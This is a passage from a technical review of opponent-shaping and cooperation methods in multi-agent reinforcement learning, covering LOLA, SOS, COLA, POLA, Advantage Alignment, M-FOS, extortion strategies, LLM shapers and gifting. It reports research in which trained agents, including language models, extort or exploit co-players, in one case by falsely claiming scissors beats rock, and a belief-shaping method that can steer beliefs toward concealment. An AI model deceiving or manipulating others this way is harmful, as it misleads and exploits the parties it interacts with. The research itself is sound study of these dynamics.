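| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA and naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA and LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

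An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its co-player is a LOLA agent or a naive learner. A naive learner also benefits from playing against a LOLA agent, although the LOLA agent benefits more. Second-order LOLA earned less against LOLA than LOLA itself did, so there was no sign of an arms race. However, the experiments included only gradient-based rivals, and an adversary using a broader search might be able to exploit LOLA.

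In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, pairs of LOLA agents settled on choosing heads and tails equally often, while naive learners never settled on a strategy. The same learning rule therefore produces stable competition in this game and cooperation in another.

In the Coin Game, the policies were neural networks and the agents estimated all gradients from play. LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. At that rate, the LOLA pair's total reward averages about 0.6 per coin, out of a possible 1.

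These agents could read their co-player's parameters. In a version without this access, each agent fitted a model to its co-player's observed behaviour and used the model's parameters instead, and the share of matching coins fell to about 60%, worth only 0.2 per coin.

### Leaving points where both should stay

Naive learners stop when neither can improve its return by a small change to its own policy. At such a point ∇<sub>2</sub>V<sup>2</sup> is zero, so the second term of the LOLA gradient is also zero. The shaping term is usually nonzero, because the agent would still benefit if its co-player changed its policy. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows that LOLA agents can therefore abandon a good outcome and both end up worse off.

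Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. The riders minimise the losses

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

Both riders want their forces, x and y, to cancel out, but each prefers to pedal forwards. Naive learners stop at any point where x + y = 1, and their losses there sum to zero. A LOLA rider pedals harder because it expects the other to ease off in response. When both riders use LOLA, neither eases off, and at a learning rate of 0.1 they settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

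Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping or SOS, restores the term that LOLA dropped and scales the shaping term by a factor s between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_1 V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^1)\,\nabla_2 V^2 + s\,\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2)\,\nabla_2 V^1.$$

With s = 0 this is LookAhead, an older method in which each agent anticipates the co-player's step without trying to change it. SOS lowers s when shaping would push the agents against the LookAhead direction, or when the naive gradients are nearly zero, which suggests that the agents are close to a resting point. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, SOS converges to stable resting points if it starts near them.

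SOS brought the average loss in the tandem game to zero. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA, while LookAhead mostly defected. LookAhead predicts what its co-player will learn but does not try to influence it, so LOLA's cooperation comes from acting to change what the co-player learns.

Stability can be a drawback, since mutual defection can also be a resting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues let shaping fade only very close to a resting point, so that the agents would not settle at a poor one.

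### Two agents that each assume the other is naive

LOLA assumes a naive co-player, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Several researchers suspected that this assumption caused the arrogance. An agent could instead assume a LOLA co-player, but then the co-player should assume the same about the agent, and so on without end. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) measured how far each agent's assumption was from what its co-player actually did, and found that going up these levels can increase the error. In the tandem game, at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the error shrank from 0.08 for LOLA to about 0.000002 at the sixth level, but at a rate of 1 it grew from 128 to 131,072.

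COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, avoids the regress by looking for a pair of learning rules that are correct about each other:

$$f_1 = \alpha\,\nabla_1 V^1(\theta^1,\, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha\,\nabla_2 V^2(\theta^1 + f_1,\, \theta^2).$$

Here f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are the steps that the two agents take from any given pair of policies, and α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. Two neural networks represent these update rules, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation. The agents then use the trained networks to update their policies.

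Making the learning rules consistent did not remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent rules can also move agents away from stable fixed points, and COLA agents did so in the tandem game. The problem evidently comes from both agents trying to shape each other. SOS suppresses the arrogance near fixed points but, unlike COLA, assumes a naive co-player, so neither method replaces the other.

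COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates. In one version of the ultimatum game, a proposer divides $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA consistently led to the fair split. In chicken, agents using SOS or LOLA's first-order expansion crashed into each other, while COLA agents swerved. An agent can benefit from threatening not to swerve if its co-player will give in, but if both make the threat and neither gives in, they crash.

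In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the look-ahead rate mattered more than consistency. At a rate of 0.03, every algorithm Willi and colleagues tested learned to defect. This fits the calculation above, in which the immediate gain from defecting dominates when η is too small. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the maximum total, although its two rules were still noticeably inconsistent. COLA also needs access to the co-player's parameters and payoffs, and the experiments covered only two-player games with a few parameters per player.

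### The same policy with different parameters

LOLA takes gradients with respect to a policy's parameters, and the same policy can be parameterized in many ways, so what LOLA learns can depend on which one is used. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A policy in that game consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for each situation, and normally each parameter controls one of them. They changed one parameter so that increasing it raised the tendency to cooperate in its own situation and lowered it twice as much in the other four. The agents could still represent exactly the same policies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. When the policies were neural networks, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection.

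This matters most when the agent can't see its co-player's parameters. The agent then has to guess what kind of network the co-player uses, and two guesses that imply the same current behaviour can lead to different predictions of what the co-player will learn.

Proximal LOLA, or POLA, therefore defines learning steps in terms of behaviour. Each agent looks for a policy that increases its return without differing too much from its present one:

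$$\pi_1' = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\bigl[V^1(\pi,\, \pi_2'(\pi)) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi)\bigr],$$

$$\pi_2'(\pi) = \arg\max_{\rho}\;\bigl[V^2(\pi,\, \rho) - \beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_2 \,\|\, \rho)\bigr].$$

D measures how differently two policies act, and the two β's set how strongly the rule penalises large changes. The second line is the agent's prediction of how its co-player will respond to a new policy π. Neither line contains parameters, so equivalent policies lead to equivalent updates, provided that each maximum is unique. LOLA roughly approximates POLA by linearising the objectives and penalising changes in parameters rather than in behaviour.

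Exact solutions usually can't be computed, so the practical versions take many small gradient steps for each update. The version that learns from sampled games also needs a simulator of the environment. Zhao and colleagues report that this version learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA, both with neural networks and when agents had to model their co-players.

Du and colleagues left inequity aversion, social value orientation and social influence out of their comparison because methods that change an agent's objective can in principle produce unconditional cooperation. Their division is close to the one between other-regarding preferences and other-influence, but they group social influence with inequity aversion and social value orientation.

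SOS and POLA still account for only one learning step by the co-player. *Learning with Learning Awareness using Meta-Values* extends LOLA to a discounted sum over many future learning steps. M-FOS, described in the next section, is also designed to influence the co-player over the longer term.

### Advantage Alignment

The methods so far calculate how a co-player's learning step depends on the agent's parameters. This dependence takes a lot of compute to calculate and is hard to estimate from samples. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the calculation with a change to the advantage used in an ordinary policy-gradient method. It builds on *LOQA* (2024), an algorithm that influences a co-player through the returns the co-player expects from its own actions.

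Their derivation starts from a policy gradient in which the co-player's policy also depends on θ<sup>1</sup>:

$$\nabla_1 V^1 = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t\,\bigl(\nabla_1 \log \pi^1(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_1 \log \pi^2(b_t \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub> is the agent's advantage at step t, and a<sub>t</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> are the two agents' actions. The second gradient is the influence. To calculate it, Duque and colleagues assume that the co-player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ<sup>2</sup>), where Q<sup>2</sup> is the return the co-player expects from that action. If we ignore the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the second gradient is β∇<sub>1</sub>Q<sup>2</sup>.

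The agent affects Q<sup>2</sup> through what it does afterwards. Leaving discounting aside, the policy gradient for the co-player's return gives

$$\nabla_1 Q^2(s_k, b_k) \approx \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t>k} A^2_t\,\nabla_1 \log \pi^1(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

Substituting this into the first equation multiplies each of the agent's advantages by all of the co-player's later ones. Collecting the terms that belong to the same action a<sub>t</sub>, and restoring the discounting, gives the modified advantage

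$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t.$$

A naive learner uses A<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub> alone. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has recently done better than it expected and negative if it has done worse. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit its co-player when the sum is positive, and actions that harm the co-player when it is negative. The sum therefore acts as a changing weight on the co-player's advantage, whereas the weight in a prosocial reward is fixed.

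Suppose that leaving a coin for the co-player has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the co-player. If the weight is 0.6, the modified advantage is 0.2 and the agent learns to leave such coins. If the weight is −0.6, the modified advantage is −2.2 and the agent learns to take them.

The formula needs no second derivatives or predicted learning step, and programmers can insert it directly into PPO. It requires the co-player's rewards during training, because the agent must estimate A<sup>2</sup>. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where every action in use has zero advantage. Advantage Alignment should therefore avoid LOLA's tendency to abandon good equilibria. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the extra term cannot move the agents away from it once they have fully converged to it.

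Duque and colleagues also claim that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment. However, their proof uses the second term of the LOLA gradient, which Foerster and colleagues dropped, and omits the shaping term. A similar argument might work for the shaping term, since it also combines effects on both agents' returns, but the published proof does not cover it.

### Results for Advantage Alignment

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In a Coin Game with a penalty of 3 instead of 2, they cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors could not exploit them. LOQA had performed about as well.

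A negotiation game allows a direct comparison with prosocial reward. Two agents simultaneously claim between 0 and 5 of each item. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the agents share it in proportion to their claims if the claims total more than 5. Suppose there are two items and each agent values a different one more. If both agents claim everything, each earns 3. If each claims only the item it values more, each earns 5. If one claims everything while the other claims only its preferred item, the first earns 5.5 and the second earns 2.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

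PPO agents trained on their own rewards claimed everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but the selfish ones exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always claimed everything. Training was unstable, though, and the evaluated agents came from the point in training when returns were highest.

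The hardest test was a seven-player version of Commons Harvest with a limited field of view. For more than two players, the formula replaces A<sup>2</sup> with the sum of all the co-players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the same extension and describes it as suitable for complicated games with many agents. One limitation is that the formula gives every co-player the same weight, based on how well the agent has done recently, so the extra term does not distinguish the co-player that caused a loss from those that did not.

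Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is a trained exploiter's, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the best competing method averaged 0.94. The competing methods included several with prosocial rewards. The result comes from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of an earlier contest, so it is little evidence of how reliably training succeeds.

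The winning agents were also less cooperative than one would expect from their score. At β = 1, the setting with the best score, each agent guarded a bush, fired its beam at anyone who came near and ate from it with moderate restraint. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 2, agents moved between bushes and left some apples on each. These agents had the highest collective return of the three settings, but greedy co-players exploited them.

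The agents trained with current or earlier versions of themselves. These partners had learned to reciprocate, but the derivation assumes a co-player that simply pursues its own return. The results therefore do not show that an Advantage Alignment agent could teach a naive learner to cooperate.

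## Learning to shape co-players over many updates: from M-FOS to language models

A LOLA agent looks one learning step ahead, and it needs its co-player's payoffs and learning rule to do so. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) removed both restrictions with M-FOS, introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. M-FOS treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a game in itself, so ordinary reinforcement learning can discover by trial and error how to influence that learning.

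### A game whose steps are episodes

One step of this higher-level game, the meta-game, is a complete episode of the ordinary game. Before each episode, the M-FOS agent observes the policies from the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next. The two agents play, and the M-FOS agent's reward for the step is its return from that episode. The co-player then updates its policy with its own learning algorithm, and the next step begins. Over a run of T episodes, the M-FOS agent maximises

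$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} V^1(\theta^1_t,\, \theta^2_t),$$

where θ<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub> and θ<sup>2</sup><sub>t</sub> are the parameters of the two policies in episode t. A policy that earns little now can therefore be worthwhile if it teaches the co-player something that pays later. In the matrix games, each run lasted 100 episodes.

The M-FOS agent treats the co-player's learning as part of how the environment changes, so the problem has only one learner. Lu and colleagues solved it with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the most successful networks. Neither method needs the co-player's rewards or any derivative of its update.

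The M-FOS agent could still see the co-player's exact probabilities in the matrix games, but in the Coin Game it saw only a record of the last episode. One network read this record and passed a summary to a second network, which played the game. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes the Good Shepherd, a method published at the same time, as a simpler version in which a single agent without memory does both jobs.

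### Results against naive learners and LOLA

Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
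| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, the M-FOS agent received more reward than mutual cooperation gives, while the naive learner received less than it would have by always defecting. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until its co-player cooperated often, then alternated between defecting and a policy that partly rewards cooperation. The naive learner changed its policy only gradually, so it was always adjusting to a policy that the M-FOS agent had already abandoned. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had not expected such complex strategies to emerge from model-free methods.

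The result against LOLA is less robust. The table shows the better of the two optimisers' results for each pairing, and only the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. With PPO, the M-FOS agent earned −1.03 and the LOLA agent −1.02, close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. LOLA can therefore be exploited, as Foerster and colleagues had thought possible, but finding the exploit took a broader search than PPO's.

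In chicken, LOLA earned 0.87 and M-FOS earned −0.94. The LOLA agent usually learned to drive straight at its co-player after a single update, while the M-FOS agent started each run with a random policy and so could not commit first. When Lu and colleagues let the M-FOS agent learn its opening policy too, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

In the Coin Game, an M-FOS agent scored 44.3 against a PPO agent, which scored −24.6. Two PPO agents scored 4.3 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.6 each. Shaping left the PPO agent much worse off than it was against another PPO agent. But the PPO agent also learned to pick up more coins of its own colour, so the mixed pair's total score, 19.7, was more than twice that of two PPO agents.

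### Extortion

This exploitation depended partly on the naive learner being slow, so Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that could see the M-FOS agent's next policy and compute a best reply to it. The M-FOS agent still earned −0.71, with a policy close to the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012.

An extortioner chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that its own long-run gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple χ of its co-player's gain:

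$$V^1 - P = \chi\,(V^2 - P).$$

The formula for these probabilities appears in general form in an appendix by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
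| Only the co-player defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability q in every round. Its average payoff rises from 1 at q = 0 to 1.91 at q = 1, so a naive learner that follows its gradient will learn to cooperate fully. The extortioner then earns 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains 2.73 and the co-player gains 0.91. The co-player cannot improve on this by changing its own strategy, because any defection that lowers the extortioner's payoff also lowers its own.

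Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1, and shares the gain equally. But a selfish agent facing a naive learner has no reason to choose it, because tit-for-tat would earn the agent 3 and extortion earns 3.73.

### How two extortioners come to cooperate

If both players use the strategy above, each one's gain must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player earns 1, as under mutual defection. But each player's strategy also makes cooperation the other's best reply, so if both keep learning, each has an incentive to cooperate more.

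Meulemans and colleagues base a three-step account of cooperation on this. They use exact returns in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. They call an agent learning-aware if it learns from how its co-players' policies change over many episodes, as an M-FOS agent does.

First, learning-aware agents trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started out always defecting. Over 64 training runs, the formula for extortion fitted the resulting policies well but random policies badly. Second, when two of these extortioners trained against each other, both moved to cooperation. Third, a population of naive and learning-aware agents combines these incentives. A learning-aware agent gains more from naive learners by learning extortion instead of constant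 defection, and gains more from other learning-aware agents by giving up extortion for cooperation.

The third step explains why groups made up only of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. Without naive learners, an agent never sees a co-player learn during its training episodes, so it gets no evidence that reciprocating would change anyone's behaviour.

In the mixed group, constant defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a defector profits if it sometimes cooperates after its co-player cooperates, which teaches naive learners to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. Agents that started from tit-for-tat adopted such policies and still cooperated fully with one another.

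The account also helps explain how M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes two versions of M-FOS, one that trains against naive learners and commonly exploits them, and one that trains against another M-FOS agent and ends in reciprocity. In the second version, Lu and colleagues began training with only naive co-players and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents, because training from scratch was unstable. On Meulemans and colleagues' account, this schedule worked because the agents first learned to extort others and then faced extortion themselves.

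LOLA also fits this account. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. With few look-ahead steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the co-player, which is itself trying to extort, and LOLA pairs cooperate. With 20 steps, the simulated learner has moved so far from the co-player's policy that only the incentive to extort remains, and both agents end up with low rewards.

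In these experiments, no agent's objective includes its co-player's welfare. The same selfish objective leads an agent to extort a learner that gives in, cooperate with another extortioner, and defect in a group with no one to shape. The designer influences the outcome mainly by choosing whom the agents train with, whereas a prosocial reward sets in advance how much an agent will give up for its co-player, whoever that is.

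### Estimating the effect of one action on a learner

Exact returns are available only in small games. In larger games, an agent must estimate from experience how its actions affect a co-player's learning. This is hard because a naive learner usually averages over a batch of B games before it updates. An action in one game affects only 1/B of the update, but the update changes the co-player's behaviour in all B games.

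Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient, COALA-PG, that takes this into account. It credits an action in game b with

$$\frac{1}{B}\,R^{\,b}_{\text{this episode}} \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{\,b'}_{\text{later episodes}},$$

where the first R is the reward that the agent collects in the rest of the current episode of game b, and the second is its reward in all later episodes of game b′. It then adds up the resulting gradients over the batch. The M-FOS rule lacks the first factor of 1/B, so it gives the current episode too much weight. With a batch of 16, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, that weight is 16 times too large, and the incentive to teach the co-player almost disappears.

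The difference affected how agents behaved after training. Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks whose memory covered 20 episodes of 10 rounds each. Three quarters of their co-players were naive learners, and the agents had to work out from play which kind they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners, but under the M-FOS rule the whole group defected. Lu and colleagues had avoided this problem in the prisoner's dilemma because they calculated returns exactly.

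Meulemans and colleagues then tested a small two-player version of Clean Up, in which agents can freeze each other for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do most of the cleaning and to use the freezing beam less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods. When two COALA-PG agents met, they shared the cleaning more evenly and rarely froze each other. In the experiments with mixed populations, the naive learners started as copies of the trained agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too many episodes. The experiment therefore shows how COALA-PG agents can redirect a competent co-player, but it gives little evidence about whether they can teach a beginner.

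### Learning within a single episode

In all this work, the designer divides agents into naive ones that learn quickly and learning-aware ones that learn slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that one kind of agent can play both roles. Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the history of the episode so far before each move. Such a network can adapt to its co-player during an episode without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. This adaptation is much like what a naive learner does between episodes. Training then changes the network's parameters slowly, and the network can thereby learn to exploit the way its co-players adapt.

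The game was a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used by Meulemans and colleagues. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The fixed strategy's five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it faced.

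Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement or PPI, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, a PPI agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the return Q̂ from each action. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to

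$$p(a)\,\exp\bigl(\beta\,\hat Q(a)\bigr),$$

where p(a) is the network's prediction of its own action. Retraining on the resulting games builds the improved choices into the next round of predictions. The researchers first trained the network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, and then ran 30 phases of 20,000 games each.

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another on average over ten random seeds. Neither algorithm includes a shaping term or takes several of a co-player's updates into account. Both treat co-players as part of the environment during training, so the agents are naive learners by the definition used so far. Naive learners can therefore learn to cooperate if they have enough memory and varied enough co-players, though here the designers supplied the variety.

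### Two changes that lead back to defection

Weis and colleagues made two changes to the setup, and either one led to mutual defection.

In the first, they told each agent at the start of an episode whom it was playing, giving it the probabilities of a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. An agent with this information can play its best reply from the first round. It doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so its co-players have no adaptation to exploit, and there is no pressure towards extortion.

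The second change removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training games with random moves. The agents then had no reason to learn to identify different co-players. The result resembles the failure of Meulemans and colleagues' groups without naive learners, although here the fixed strategies had played the naive learners' role. A fixed strategy cannot learn, so it must contribute indirectly. It gives an agent a reason to become adaptable, which makes the agent open to influence from other learners.

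### A staged test of the mechanism

Weis and colleagues then produced the steps of this explanation one at a time, mainly with PPI agents.

They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it found the best reply within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its tendency to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unequal terms. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within an episode, and training then made both more cooperative from one episode to the next.

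PPI produced only weak extortion in the second step. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, which was more than its co-player earned but less than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. The A2C version earned about 1.25, but its behaviour was irregular and looked like a trick against one particular opponent. The third step was also less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later fell back into defection.

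Since A2C agents cooperated when they trained in the mixed pool throughout, continued play against fixed strategies may help keep cooperation stable. The staged test shows that each step can happen, and snapshots from the mixed training suggest that something similar happened there. Partway through that training, learners tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against a fixed strategy once they had identified it as one that did not reciprocate, so their cooperation with other learners evidently did not come from a general concern for co-players.

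### Exploitation by a language model

Weis and colleagues suggest that language models may be well suited to learning cooperation in this way, because they already learn in context and train on varied data. However, the networks they used were small, and experiments with language models have used more direct methods.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts M-FOS to language models with an algorithm called ShapeLLM. The model is Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and it chooses each action by producing a single token. M-FOS uses a separate network to track the co-player's learning, but ShapeLLM puts this information in the prompt. Before each round, the shaper reads the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. The co-player, a copy of the same model trained with PPO, updates after every episode, while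 the shaper updates only at the end of the trial.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive models learned to defect and earned 1 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and its co-player 0.10. Extortion cannot explain the co-player's score, because it leaves the co-player at least as well off as mutual defection. During training, the shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a time so that its co-player would keep cooperating, and finally reduced it again. By the end, the co-player was cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. One likely reason is that a policy-gradient learner that rarely defects has little experience from which to learn that defecting would earn it more.

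The shaper did just as well against co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In chicken, it earned 2.98 and its co-player earned 1.01. When one of two naive models received a similar running summary, limited to the current episode, it did not achieve such results, so the extra information alone does not explain them.

### Cooperation with and without a changed reward

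In the stag hunt, ShapeLLM benefited both players. Pairs of naive models averaged 1.30 each, because nine in ten runs ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, both hunted stag and earned 3.96 each. The shaper didn't need other-regarding preferences, because the best outcome for one player in a stag hunt is also the best for the other.

To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to raise the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome. They did not change its other payoffs. The shaper then led its co-player to cooperate, and the two earned 5.88 and 2.86 respectively. This approach combines the two groups of methods, because the researchers gave the shaper a preference for the outcome that is best for the pair, and the shaper then influenced its co-player to reach it.

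When the researchers instead gave the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects in the resulting equilibrium. This sum corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1, which removes both greed and fear, so the shaper has no reason to withhold cooperation. The altered payoff removes only greed, as guilt does, so defection remains the shaper's best reply to a defector.

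Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, got language models to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without changing what they were rewarded for. They first showed that models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when trained on their own rewards in three two-player games, although they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers had labelled the moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that the models would not recognise the game.

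Trust-and-Split, the most demanding of the three games, involves conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins, sharing them in proportion to their claims if the claims total more than ten. If the player who values the coins more always gets all of them, each player averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. Models trained on their own rewards told each other the truth about their hands and then each claimed all the coins.

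Piche and colleagues compared these greedy models with models trained on the sum of both rewards and with models trained by Advantage Alignment. The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, and the figures are averages over eight seeds.

| Pairing | First model's reward | Second model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards and summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
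| Summed rewards and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained to maximize total reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but a greedy model could easily exploit them. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against exploitation. They also took somewhat more than their share from the unconditional cooperators, as one would expect of agents that don't value their co-player's welfare.

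When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term and kept the rest of the training procedure, every run became greedy. The term is therefore necessary for cooperation but not always enough, since two of the eight runs with it also became greedy. A trial with a different model, Olmo 3, failed on all three seeds. Advantage Alignment uses the other agents' rewards only in training, so the finished model does not need them.

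The researchers also trained a selfish model against a frozen Advantage Alignment model. It learned to cooperate, because the frozen model punished greedy claims and forgave them once its co-player returned to fair ones. The earlier work on Advantage Alignment had not shown this. When trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the same kind of selfish model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

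### Shaping beliefs

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets a co-player's beliefs instead of its policy. The agent predicts how its co-player will revise its beliefs over the next few steps and works out how its own actions would change those beliefs. The agent's reward function, rather than an instruction to be honest or to deceive, determines whether it steers them towards cooperation, concealment or confusion. The method improved behaviour in controlled games with mixed motives, but in richer games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the size of the gradients and to errors in the agent's estimates of future return.

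## Paying co-players: gifting, learned incentives and reward sharing

Opponent shapers such as LOLA and M-FOS influence a co-player through their moves in the game. An agent that can transfer reward can do this more directly by paying its co-player to cooperate. Du and colleagues class gifting as an other-regarding preference and Learning to Incentivise Others (LIO) as other-influence, although in both one agent pays another. Whether this distinction makes sense depends on why the agent pays and what the payment leads the recipient to value.

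### Gifting in Commons Harvest

Gifting adds one action to those an agent already has, and this action hands reward to other agents. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left the learning algorithm unchanged, so their agents had to discover by trial and error when giving was worthwhile. They compared three rules:

- Under the zero-sum rule, an agent can give as often as it likes, but it loses as much as it gives.
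- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent has 40 to give away per episode. It loses nothing by giving and cannot keep what is left.
- Under the replenishable rule, the budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent eats.

The two budget rules add new reward to the group, so if the budget is large enough, agents might pursue gifts instead of apples. Researchers still use such simple rules. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026), agents make a separate yes-or-no decision about gifting, under either a zero-sum rule or a fixed budget.

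Lupu and Precup trained groups of ten agents in Commons Harvest with deep Q-learning. A gift was worth 1, shared equally among all agents within range of a beam. A second beam with the same range removed its targets from the game for 25 steps. The agents could not tell one another apart.

Without gifting, returns collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. They recovered once the agents had learned to remove one another often enough for the apples to support those that remained. Returns collapsed in the same way under both budget rules. With zero-sum gifts, returns dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. All the groups ended at a similar level, and by then the agents had almost stopped giving.

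Part of the benefit was accidental. Agents take random actions early in training, and a random gift lowers the giver's reward by 1 only if another agent is in range. A zero-sum agent can avoid this loss by removing whoever is in front of it, so it learns to aim before the apples run short. This explanation depends on the giver losing reward, but not on the recipient gaining it.

Lupu and Precup also found some evidence that the gifts encouraged restraint. They disabled both beams in saved copies of the agents and compared how the copies harvested. Among copies saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, those from the zero-sum groups, which were still giving at that stage, harvested more sustainably than the others. Later copies were as greedy as the rest. A control action that took the same amount of reward from the agent but gave it to nobody would show how much the gifts themselves contributed.

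### Why selfish agents stop giving

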